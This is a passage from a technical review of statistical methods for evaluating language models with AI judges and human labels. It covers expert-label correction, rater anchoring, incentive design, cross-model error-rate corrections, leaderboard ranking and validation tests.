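When the target is an expert consensus, the evaluator can correct ordinary raters' labels in the same way that those labels correct the judge. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, have two people label each selected item, then send some of these items to an expert with a known probability ρ. A model predicts the expert's label from the two human labels and the automated score. If M is that prediction and A is the expert's label, the corrected label is

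M + (A − M)/ρ if the expert reviews the item, and M otherwise

The corrected label then replaces H in the active estimator. The estimator's average over repeated sampling equals A, even if the two raters are biased or make the same mistakes.

The expert can review disagreements more often, but must also review some items on which the two raters agree. Otherwise, errors that both raters make would remain in the estimate, just as the judge's confident errors do when people check only its uncertain verdicts. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the method had a root mean squared error 10% to 17% lower than using the expert labels alone, provided the ordinary labels were informative. These experiments estimated regression coefficients. The method also assumes that the expert's labels are correct.

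Without expert labels, a correction needs stronger assumptions. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses two human labels per item to remove the bias from random labelling errors, though this makes the standard errors larger. In its simulations, standard corrections that treated the human labels as correct did not improve as the machine's predictions got better, because the errors in the human labels remained. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels, assuming that their errors are independent given the true label and the recorded information about the item. Raters who fall for the same persuasive mistake would violate that assumption unless the recorded information captures what misled them.

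### When more than one label is reasonable

A single rater may also consider two labels reasonable, for example because the instructions don't define "toxic" precisely. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks hide this indeterminacy by forcing the rater to choose one label.

Suppose 20% of raters consider only "toxic" reasonable for a comment, 50% only "not toxic" and 30% both. If those 30% split evenly when forced to pick one label, 35% of raters will answer "toxic", although 50% would accept that label. The forced choices would look the same if 35% accepted only "toxic" and 65% only "not toxic". A platform that removes any comment at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove this one in the first case but not in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove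 that the labels raters accept can be determined from forced choices only if the instructions say what to do when several labels are reasonable.

This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge, because judges and people may resolve the same doubt differently. In one toxicity task, the researchers compared eight judges' decisions to allow or block comments with people's decisions. Mistral Small matched people best but came seventh when the judges were ranked by agreement with forced choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The published version covers 11 tasks and nine models. In it, Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by their own method.

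The human labels in this comparison were partly hypothetical, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers used a range of assumptions to calculate which labels people would have accepted. When they assumed that people who chose the negative label would rarely have accepted the positive one, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the researchers' own measure.

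They recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions, or letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. For existing forced-choice data, they suggest asking both kinds of question about a small subset. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

### Showing raters the judge's verdict

Labelling tools often show a person the judge's verdict to approve or change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers that tested whether seeing the verdict changes the labels people give. The main task was to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

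The experimenters scored GPT-4's labels by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed themes and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the people labelling had seen the suggestions. The suggestions did not make labelling faster.

Agreement between raters cannot reveal this problem, because the suggestions also made raters agree more. These raters were crowdworkers making subjective judgments, so the effect may be smaller for experts or for tasks with clearer answers.

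In a combined pipeline, such anchoring hides part of the judge's bias. If raters labeling the example pool accepted half of the judge's wrong verdicts, they would measure a bias of 3 points instead of 6, and the corrected estimate would be 83%. Inverse-probability weights cannot fix this, because the labels are biased toward the judge's scores.

Showing raters the evidence without the AI's verdict may be safer. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output for the 280 low-confidence sentences. Search results and quoted evidence alone raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, with no sign of harm where the AI's verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did significantly worse on the sentences it had got wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdicts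 and confidence made them less accurate.

### Paying raters to check

Raters who see an AI verdict that is usually correct also have little reason to check it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a rater who can either accept the AI's label without effort or spend effort looking for mistakes.

Suppose careful checking takes effort that the rater values at 10 cents, and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct label by 8 percentage points, so a bonus of $1.25 per correct label makes checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be $12.50. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit to motivate checking as the AI's error rate approaches zero. In an active sample, the incentive to check is therefore weakest on answers that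 the judge seems almost certain to get right, and the labels on those answers also get the largest weights.

Their solution is to show a deliberately wrong AI label on a random share of tasks and pay a bonus when the rater corrects it. The evaluator must know the right answers to these *sentinel tasks*. If they make up 10% of the work, a bonus of $1.25 on those tasks alone is enough in the example, however accurate the AI is on the rest. The bonus costs about 10 cents per task, averaged over all tasks.

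The active estimator also changes. If r is the share of sentinel tasks and c is the share of AI errors that raters catch, the correction for each ordinary labelled answer becomes

(H − G) / (π × (1 − r) × c)

Dividing by 1 − r corrects for the sentinel tasks, which don't enter the estimate, and dividing by c corrects for missed errors. In the example pool, raters who catch 80% of errors would measure a bias of 4.8 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives the true 6 points. But if they caught only 60% and the evaluator assumed 80%, the estimate would be 81.5%. The formula also assumes that raters never change a correct AI label to a wrong one.

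With a constant bonus, the best π is still proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. Yin and colleagues report that their combined design cost about 80% less than the alternatives on an election survey and 70% less on protein data. These savings come from simulated raters with an assumed relation between effort, cost and accuracy, so they may not hold for real people. An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by hiding the judge's verdict, though raters could still consult a chatbot of their own.

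### One label per answer, or several?

An evaluator could respond to noisy labels by collecting several for each answer. If the target is the average rating of a random rater, this is usually a waste. With B labels in total and k on each randomly chosen answer, the variance is

[k × (variance of s between answers) + average of s(1 − s)] / B

When the total number of human labels is fixed, collecting one label per answer is best, because the variation between answers is multiplied by k, the number of labels per answer. Suppose the example pool's total variance of 0.16 is made up of 0.10 from variation between answers and 0.06 from disagreement. The standard error of the average of 500 human labels is then 1.8 points with one label per answer and 2.3 points with two. If the judge's scores are used to correct the estimate, the same argument applies to s − G.

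*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern when people compared several systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But the best choice depends on the measure. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), extra ratings per item helped more than extra items when the measure was mean absolute error.

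Repeated labels can also help if the target is a consensus. For the disputed answers above, a single rater contradicts the majority 30% of the time, while a majority vote of five independent raters does so about 16% of the time. But voting does not remove mistakes that raters share. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, taking the majority vote of an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%.

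The number of raters matters too, because one person's strictness affects every label they give. If raters' average pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, dividing 500 labels among ten people adds an error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the sampling error. Dividing them among 100 people adds 0.5 points. The evaluator should assign answers to raters at random, so that a strict rater doesn't get all the answers from one stratum.

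## Can labels gathered for one model be used to compare several?

Comparing ten models with 500 human labels each takes 5,000 labels. Evaluators can use fewer labels by labeling only one model's answers, measuring the judge's error rates on them, and using those rates to correct the judge's scores for all the models. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model's answers.

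Labels gathered for one model probably can't be used to compare several if the judge favours long answers or shares the mistakes of the models it grades, because models differ in how long their answers are and which mistakes they make. A judge may also prefer answers from its own model family, but the evidence is mixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on several web agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on websites) with experts' verdicts. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failed attempts 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Eleven of the 14 same-family comparisons showed no clear difference.

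### How a shared correction magnifies a false gap

The model in the example pool (model A) and a second model (model B) both pass 80% by human standards. The judge's sensitivity is 0.975 for both, but its specificity is 0.6 for A and only 0.5 for B, perhaps because B's bad answers are better written. The judge passes 86% of A's answers and 0.975 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 88% of B's, so B seems 2 points better.

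The evaluator now applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to both scores, using the error rates measured on A's answers. A's estimate is again 80%, which is right, but B's is (0.88 + 0.6 − 1)/0.575 = 83.5%. The false gap has grown from 2 points to 3.5. The specificity cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

corrected gap = (judge's score for B − judge's score for A) / J

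If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the gap in its scores is J times the true gap, and dividing by J restores the true gap. But the division also magnifies any gap that comes from unequal error rates. Fiedler shows that changing the estimator doesn't help, because with one model's labels, PPI++ can recover a true gap only if its weight λ is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

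Li splits the judge's gap into two parts:

judge's gap = J × true gap + δ

Here J is the judge's value for A, and δ is the part of the judge's gap that comes from unequal error rates, which is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 points in the example. The error in the gap is δ − (1 − J) × true gap without a correction and δ/J with the shared correction. The correction therefore helps when the models are far apart and hurts when they are close. If B passed 90%, the judge's gap would be 6.8 points and the corrected gap 11.7, which is closer to the true 10. If B passed only 79%, the judge would still put it 1.5 points ahead of A. The correction can't reverse that order, because it divides the gap by a positive J, and it would increase B's lead to 2.7 points.

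The evaluator could label some of B's answers to check whether the error rates match those for A. But with 500 random labels per model, people would mark only about 100 of each model's answers as failures, and a test would detect a difference between rates of 0.6 and 0.5 only about 30% of the time. With that many labels for B, the evaluator would also no longer need to borrow A's error rates.

### Comparisons with the wrong sign

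Fiedler tested shared corrections on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The correct labels came from the benchmark's answer key. A random third of the questions was labelled, and the shared correction used only Qwen's labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split equally between the two models.

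The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Judge alone | Shared correction | PPI++ with labels for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

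The judges scored Gemma 3 below Qwen in all four rows, and the shared correction made each error larger. All eight of these 95% confidence intervals lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have confidently chosen Qwen. In biology, both judges accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

Comparing the J values would have given a clear warning in biology. In mathematics, the values were closer, and their confidence intervals were compatible with no difference. The shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen, because the two models were so nearly tied that a small mismatch was enough to create one.

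PPI++ estimated the difference between the models accurately in mathematics. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but exaggerated its lead. PPI++ depends heavily on the labelled questions when the judge is weak, and the experiment used a single random split, so Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on the labelled third by chance.

### When the judge stays the same but the model changes

Developers often use a fixed judge to compare a new version of a system with an old one they already have labels for. Li tested this practice on SWE-bench Verified, where an AI agent writes a code change, or patch, to fix a reported software problem, and automated tests determine whether it works. The study covered 35 published entries that ran different models or settings in nearly the same agent program. These entries included 20 pairs of successive versions, chosen in advance. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5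 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged patches for 250 problems without seeing the tests.

The judges' error rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, and the other two judges had even wider ranges. Failed patches from more capable agents were harder to recognise. On the same problems, the judges accepted failures from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the worse half. Eight entries built on a different agent program, OpenHands, showed the same pattern on these problems.

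If a new version solves more problems, the judges will therefore tend to accept more of its failures too. On average, unequal error rates favoured the newer version by 6.8 points. The judges also tended to shrink true gaps, which offset part of this bias, so they overstated improvements by 2.8 points overall. In eight of 60 comparisons (20 pairs, each scored by three judges), the judge's interval showed an improvement that the tests could not confirm, and in three others the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected.

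The tests may be wrong in some of these cases. Li gave GPT-5.5 a sample of patches along with the maintainers' own solutions, and it disagreed with the test results on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. The rate of disagreement did not rise with the agents' ability, so such test errors don't seem to explain the pattern.

Li then corrected the judges' scores using error rates measured on the older version or, when the benchmark had no successive versions, on another agent. The table gives the average size of the error in the estimated gap.

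| Benchmark | Source of the correct labels | Judge alone | With borrowed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Automated tests | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |
| AgentRewardBench (web agents) | Experts | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Final state of a database | 7 | 28 |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | Final state of a database | 11 | 46 |

On SWE-bench, the old labels made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' typical J was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied every mismatch by about three to five and also amplified the sampling noise. In simulations where the judges' errors did not depend on the agent, borrowed error rates still increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 5.2 in the real data. The old labels may do less harm with better judges. Claude Opus 5.5 graded most of the patches before an outage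 stopped it, and its average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

A result from τ-bench shows how an agent's habits can affect a judge's scores. GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks under the benchmark's own scoring, but 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The store's policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of about seven times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The benchmark checks only whether the database ends up correct, but GPT-6 Sol also had to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. It cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge was arguably right about the policy, but it was measuring something different from the target. Error rates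 measured on GPT-4o's conversations could not have corrected for this difference.

### Labelling the same questions for both models

A safer design draws questions at random and has people label both models' answers to each one. The two estimates then share much of their sampling error. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two estimated pass rates. If the random sample happens to contain many hard questions, both estimates are too low, and the covariance is positive. For two models that pass 80%, with 500 human labels each, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points if the questions are different. If the questions are the same and the models' results have a correlation of 0.6, it falls to 1.6 points, a gain that would otherwise take 2.5 times as many labels.

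PPI++ can still use the judge's scores, applied to the difference between the two models on each question, but this saves little labelling. Li simulated this design on SWE-bench with 80 labelled problems per pair. The average 95% interval was 14.9 points wide with the labels alone, 14.2 with PPI++ and 19.8 with plain PPI. On AgentRewardBench, PPI++ reduced the width from 15.8 to 13.8 points.

A judge helps less with a difference than with a single score because two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. The true difference on a task is then usually zero, while the judge's separate mistakes on the two answers create false differences. If "gain" means the growth in the effective sample size, so that a factor of 1.3 is a gain of 0.3, then

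gain for a difference = gain for one model × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e)

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results and r_e the correlation between the judge's errors on them. The formula assumes a judge with equal error rates for both versions, and versions whose results and judge errors vary equally. On SWE-bench, r was about 0.6, and the best possible gain was 0.08 for a difference and 0.13 for a single version.

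Choosing tasks actively did not help either. When the simulated evaluator labelled more of the tasks where the judge gave the two versions different verdicts, the interval on SWE-bench was 15.0 points wide, no narrower than with random tasks and no judge.

Small differences therefore still take many tasks to detect. Li considers two versions that differ by 5 points and have different results on a quarter of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference on future tasks, an evaluator needs both versions' results on 778 tasks without a judge, or about 613 with a judge as informative as those on AgentRewardBench. Many benchmarks don't have that many tasks.

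### A good sample for one model can be a poor one for another

When a human label is the correct answer to a question, evaluators can use it to score every model. If the label is instead a grade for a particular generated answer, they can reuse only the choice of questions, and people must grade each new model's answers to them.

Suppose an evaluator used active sampling for model A and selected 310 questions that are easy for A and 190 that are hard for it. Model C has the same 80% pass rate as A, and the judge's error rates on C's hard and easy questions match those on A's. But all 2,000 questions that are hard for C are easy for A. A plain average over the selected questions gives A 71% and C about 82%. The two models are equally good but appear 11 points apart because the selection favored questions that are hard for A.

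Inverse-probability weights remove this bias for both models, since the chances of selection are known and don't depend on C's labels. But the estimate for C is still less precise than it would be with random selection. The active estimator has a standard error of 1.31 points for A and 1.58 for C, compared with 1.44 for either model with random selection. Mixing the active probabilities equally with uniform ones gives standard errors of 1.34 points for A and 1.49 for C.

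A sample for comparing two models needs different probabilities from a sample for scoring one. The square-root rule still applies, but to the difference between the judge's errors on the two models' answers. A question on which the judge wrongly passes both answers needs no extra labels, because the mistakes cancel. These differences vary from pair to pair, so with many models no single sample suits every comparison.

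### Better estimates, worse choice of winner

Liu and colleagues tested whether unequal sampling helps pick the best of the 19 AttributedQA systems. They shuffled the 1,000 questions once per run and used the same order for every system, so that the systems shared many labelled questions. They gave each system 250 labels and compared the proportional and score-based quotas described earlier.

The unequal, score-based quotas reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but they led to the best system being picked in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, they led to the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas.

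When each system's quotas follow its own scores, the systems' sampling errors covary less, so less of the error cancels in the difference between two systems. This loss of covariance accounts for about 80% of the increase in variance averaged over all pairs of systems.

Lost covariance matters much less for choosing the winner, accounting for only 9% and 22% of the increase in the comparisons between the best system and its two closest rivals. The rest comes from the separate estimates. The best system, RTR + rerank, was one of the six that the unequal quotas harmed, and its squared error rose by 51%. Most of the estimates improved, but that could not make up for the worse estimate of the best system.

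When each system had its own random order of questions, the unequal quotas ordered pairs of systems slightly better than proportional ones. They still found the winner less often (96.0% against 98.0%). Adaptive quotas don't always have this effect. The mixture of half learned and half score-based quotas from the section on pilots picked the best system in 99.4% of runs and put fewer pairs in the wrong order than proportional quotas did, although it was slightly worse at finding the top three.

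### Ranking models from people's choices

Public leaderboards such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rank models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The votes often leave the ranking very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the plausible ranks for the top model ran from 1 to 29. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines an AI judge with active sampling for such leaderboards. The platform's sampling rule chooses which pair of models people compare next, instead of which answers they label. The method, PP-Rank, estimates the ranking from the resulting votes.

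The ranking uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every model a score β and sets the probability that model i beats model j to

1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

These scores are only an approximation, because one model may be better at poetry and another at code. The best-fitting scores therefore depend on which pairs people compare most often. Two platforms with different sampling rules could rank the same models differently, however many votes they collected.

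PP-Rank solves this by weighting each vote by 1/π, where π is the chance that the platform would choose that pair. The judge predicts the winner for every pair of models on a large set of prompts that have no human votes. The human votes then correct the judge's predictions, as in PPI++, and the weight on the predictions can differ between pairs. Every pair still receives human votes, so the method doesn't assume that the judge errs equally on all models.

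Sargent and colleagues tested it on ten models with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the judge assessed. With pairs chosen at random and no judge, the confidence intervals correctly singled out the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating the votes on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. The "human" votes in this test came from a reward model, an AI model trained to predict human preferences. These votes may be easier for the judge to predict than real ones.

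The weights were essential. In a test that mostly compared the current top five models, PP-Rank's nominal 90% intervals for the differences between models' scores contained each true difference at least 88% of the time. The lowest rate was 40% with unweighted votes alone and zero with ordinary PPI++, which assumes random sampling.

A good judge can also let the platform compare expensive models less often. In a fully simulated test, PP-Rank cut the cost of running the models by 53% without losing precision when the judge knew the true probability of each preference. The saving was 14% with a mediocre judge and almost nothing with an uninformative one. But Sargent and colleagues prove that, because human preferences are noisy, the estimate of a pair's win rate keeps improving at the usual rate as votes accumulate only if the chance of comparing that pair does not shrink to zero.

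## How can one tell whether such a pipeline works?

Saying that a pipeline works can mean that the judge grades like a human annotator, that the estimate is close to the target, or that decisions based on the estimate turn out well. These claims need different evidence, because a judge can grade much like a person and still have a 6-point bias, and an accurate estimate of human ratings may not predict how users will respond to a product.

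### Does the judge grade like a person?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge can take an annotator's place. At least three people label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the judge labels them too. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well the judge agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the excluded annotator does.
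2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost. The paper uses an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
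4. Repeat this for every annotator and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three experts label 100 items, and against each of them the judge does better on 10 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 85% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. With the 20-point margin for experts, the test statistic is (5 − 20)/5 = −3, so the judge passes even though it does slightly worse than the people it would replace. With the 10-point margin, the statistic is −1 and the judge fails.

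Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On every dataset except MT-Bench, at least one model passed. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes only if the replacement raises disagreement among the three labels by significantly less than 10% (at the 5% level). When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

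Neither test measures judge bias. Suppose three raters each disagree with the consensus on a random 10% of the answers in the example pool, the same rate as the judge. With 100 items and the margin for experts, the judge would almost always pass the first test, even though its average is 6 points too high. The tests also cannot reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators, because both tests measure only agreement.

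### Why agreement and reliability coefficients mislead

A judge can reach a high agreement rate by accepting almost everything. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and the official answer was doubtful for 19 pairs, where no more than half of them chose it. Accepting every official answer would therefore have given about 94.5% agreement with the majority. Three language models that picked the better sentence in each pair reached 93.7% to 95.3%, higher than a panel of five people, but they found only 9% to 20% of the doubtful answers, compared with 47% for a single person.

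The models' mistakes also favoured the systems being tested. Across BLiMP and a similar French dataset, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged some pairs even though people agreed with the official answers. Ten open language models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on pairs where both people and Gemini accepted the official answers. Removing every flagged pair raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged.

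Arawjo describes a case in which six AI judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. On 30 random essays per topic, the judges' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers often call values above 0.6 "substantial".) A standard test on the judges' scores showed a significant difference between topics, with a p-value of 0.0002, but human ratings of all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

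Arawjo repeated the study with 300 different random sets of human labels. The median kappa was still 0.63, so the judges would still have looked trustworthy, but a test with a PPI correction found a difference in only 5% of the repetitions. In simulations with five-point ratings, uncorrected tests gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can become statistically significant when a judge's ratings have little random noise.

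Some evaluators also use reliability coefficients that need no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these can describe the answers more than the judge. One of them, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. For K items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

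Claude Haiku 4.5 graded constructed science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so the low value was not evidence of a poor judge. KR-20 was low because the average correlation between checklist items was only about 0.1, a result of how Zhu had constructed the answers. In simulations, a judge with a constant error rate of 4.7% had a KR-20 anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

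Two other coefficients can be mistaken for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, but even error-free verdicts scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on one and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on correct labels, and reporting the judge's two error rates separately. Claude accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, a leniency that none of the coefficients could show.

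### Can active sampling choose the validation items?

Human labels for checking a judge are expensive too, so evaluators may want to choose actively which items people label. This risks the same circularity as before, because people may rarely see the mistakes that the judges share.

Knowing each response's chance of being selected for human labelling solves much of this problem. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, had DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judge 3,000 responses. Without seeing the verdicts, an author labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and a random 252 on which they agreed. When the two groups were weighted by their share of the 3,000 responses, DeepSeek agreed with the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%.

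Without the weights, DeepSeek's agreement would have been about 77%, because responses on which it and Claude disagreed made up half of the labelled sample but only 8.4% of all responses. The sample also had to include responses on which they agreed, because the published rates imply that more than half of DeepSeek's mistakes were among them. An evaluator who checked only disagreements would have missed all of these mistakes.

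*Metric Match* estimates the correlation between a judge's scores and people's by selecting which items people label. It draws 20 random subsets and calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with those of other AI models in each. People then label the subset whose correlation is closest to the one in the full dataset. Across 15 sets of human ratings and four measures of correlation, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and it took about a third fewer labels to reach the same average error. In a medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saved about $1,040 in expert time.

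However, the method beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. It does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, and it works only if subsets that represent the relation between AI models also represent the relation between the judge and people. The selected labels measure whether the judge ranks answers as people do, but not whether its average score is too high. They also cannot replace a random sample for correcting the judge, because the method does not calculate each item's probability of being selected.

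*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier paper by the same group (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues), compares seven ways of selecting the items. It reports that, in the best case, precision was 41% better than with random sampling for the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters. The intraclass correlation combines noise and bias in a single number, so even a precise estimate would not reveal the judge's bias.

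### Is the estimate accurate?

*Replay*, which Liu and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier, tests the estimate itself. The evaluator takes an older, fully labelled pool, hides the labels and runs the whole pipeline on it many times. The runs show the estimate's bias and scatter, how often its intervals contain the true value, and how often the pipeline exceeds its budget.

To find out which parts of the pipeline help, the evaluator should change one part at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with their uniform control and shuffled scores. The pipeline also needs to beat a good simple method, such as the mean of human scores on a stratified sample.

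In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) warn that root mean squared error, a common way to read replay results, can hide a bias. When they used active testing to estimate a text classifier's accuracy, this error stayed near 3.5 points from 10 to 100 labels. But beyond about 60 labels, the estimates were consistently too high, which the error did not reveal because their scatter was shrinking.

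With enough replays of the pipeline, a significance test rejects an estimator for even a trivial bias. Suppose an estimator is 0.3 points too high on average and has a standard error of 1.3 points. Over 1,000 replays, the average estimate has a standard error of only 0.04 points, so the bias is highly significant although it hardly matters. Zhu and colleagues propose testing instead whether the bias lies within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, this estimator passes easily. The spread of individual estimates still needs a separate check, because an evaluator normally runs the pipeline only once.

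Replay can also overestimate how well the pipeline works. Public datasets may have been in the judge's training data, as Calderon and colleagues point out, and a new model may make mistakes that the judge has never encountered.

### What can a random audit detect?

An evaluator can check the estimate for the current pool by reserving some labels for a random audit. These labels must not influence the judge's prompt, the sampling probabilities or the estimate itself.

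If a share f of the answers hides a confident judge error, the probability that n random labels include at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

In the example pool, where the judge is confidently wrong on 2% of answers, 149 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. If the errors affect only 0.5% of answers, the audit needs about 600 labels. It also needs more labels if the raters miss some of the judge's mistakes. If they notice only 80% of them, the audit needs about 186 labels at the 2% error rate.

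Finding an error does not show how common such errors are. At an error rate of 2%, an audit of 150 answers would find three on average, but three errors in 150 are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 5.7%. If the audit finds none, the evaluator can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 2%.

The audit is also a rough check on the overall pass rate. With 150 labels, its 95% interval is about ±6.4 points, or ±5 points with a PPI correction, compared with about ±2.6 points for the active estimate in the example pool when the error rates are known. The audit can therefore expose a serious failure, but it cannot confirm that the active estimate is accurate to within a point or two. Afterwards, the evaluator can combine the audit labels with the others to improve the estimate, but the audit labels then no longer provide an independent check.

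### How many human labels should an evaluator plan for?

Many evaluators validate a judge on a convenient sample and then discard the human ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping them in the estimate and planning their number in advance. Let n* be the number of human labels needed without a judge, N the number of answers the judge scores and ρ² the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human labels. Rearranging Kim's variance equation gives the number of randomly chosen human labels:

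n = n* × N × (1 − ρ²) / (N − n* × ρ²)

If n* is 200, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 answers, people need to label 65 of them. More judge scores would help little, because the number of human labels, n, cannot fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. In the example pool, where ρ² is 0.44, about 287 human labels plus the judge's scores match the precision of 500 human labels alone.

The main risk is that the pilot overestimates ρ². With a pilot estimate of 0.6, the evaluator would plan only 206 labels, which would be worth about 360 instead of the intended 500. Kim recommends using a deliberately low value or checking a range of plausible ones.

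Kim also considers two groups of 500 answers, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan that matches 200 human labels with the fewest labels has people label 33 answers in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. The formula for random selection gives about 101, so uneven allocation saves only about seven labels. The largest saving Kim reports from uneven allocation is 12.9%.

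### Does a better score lead to a better decision?

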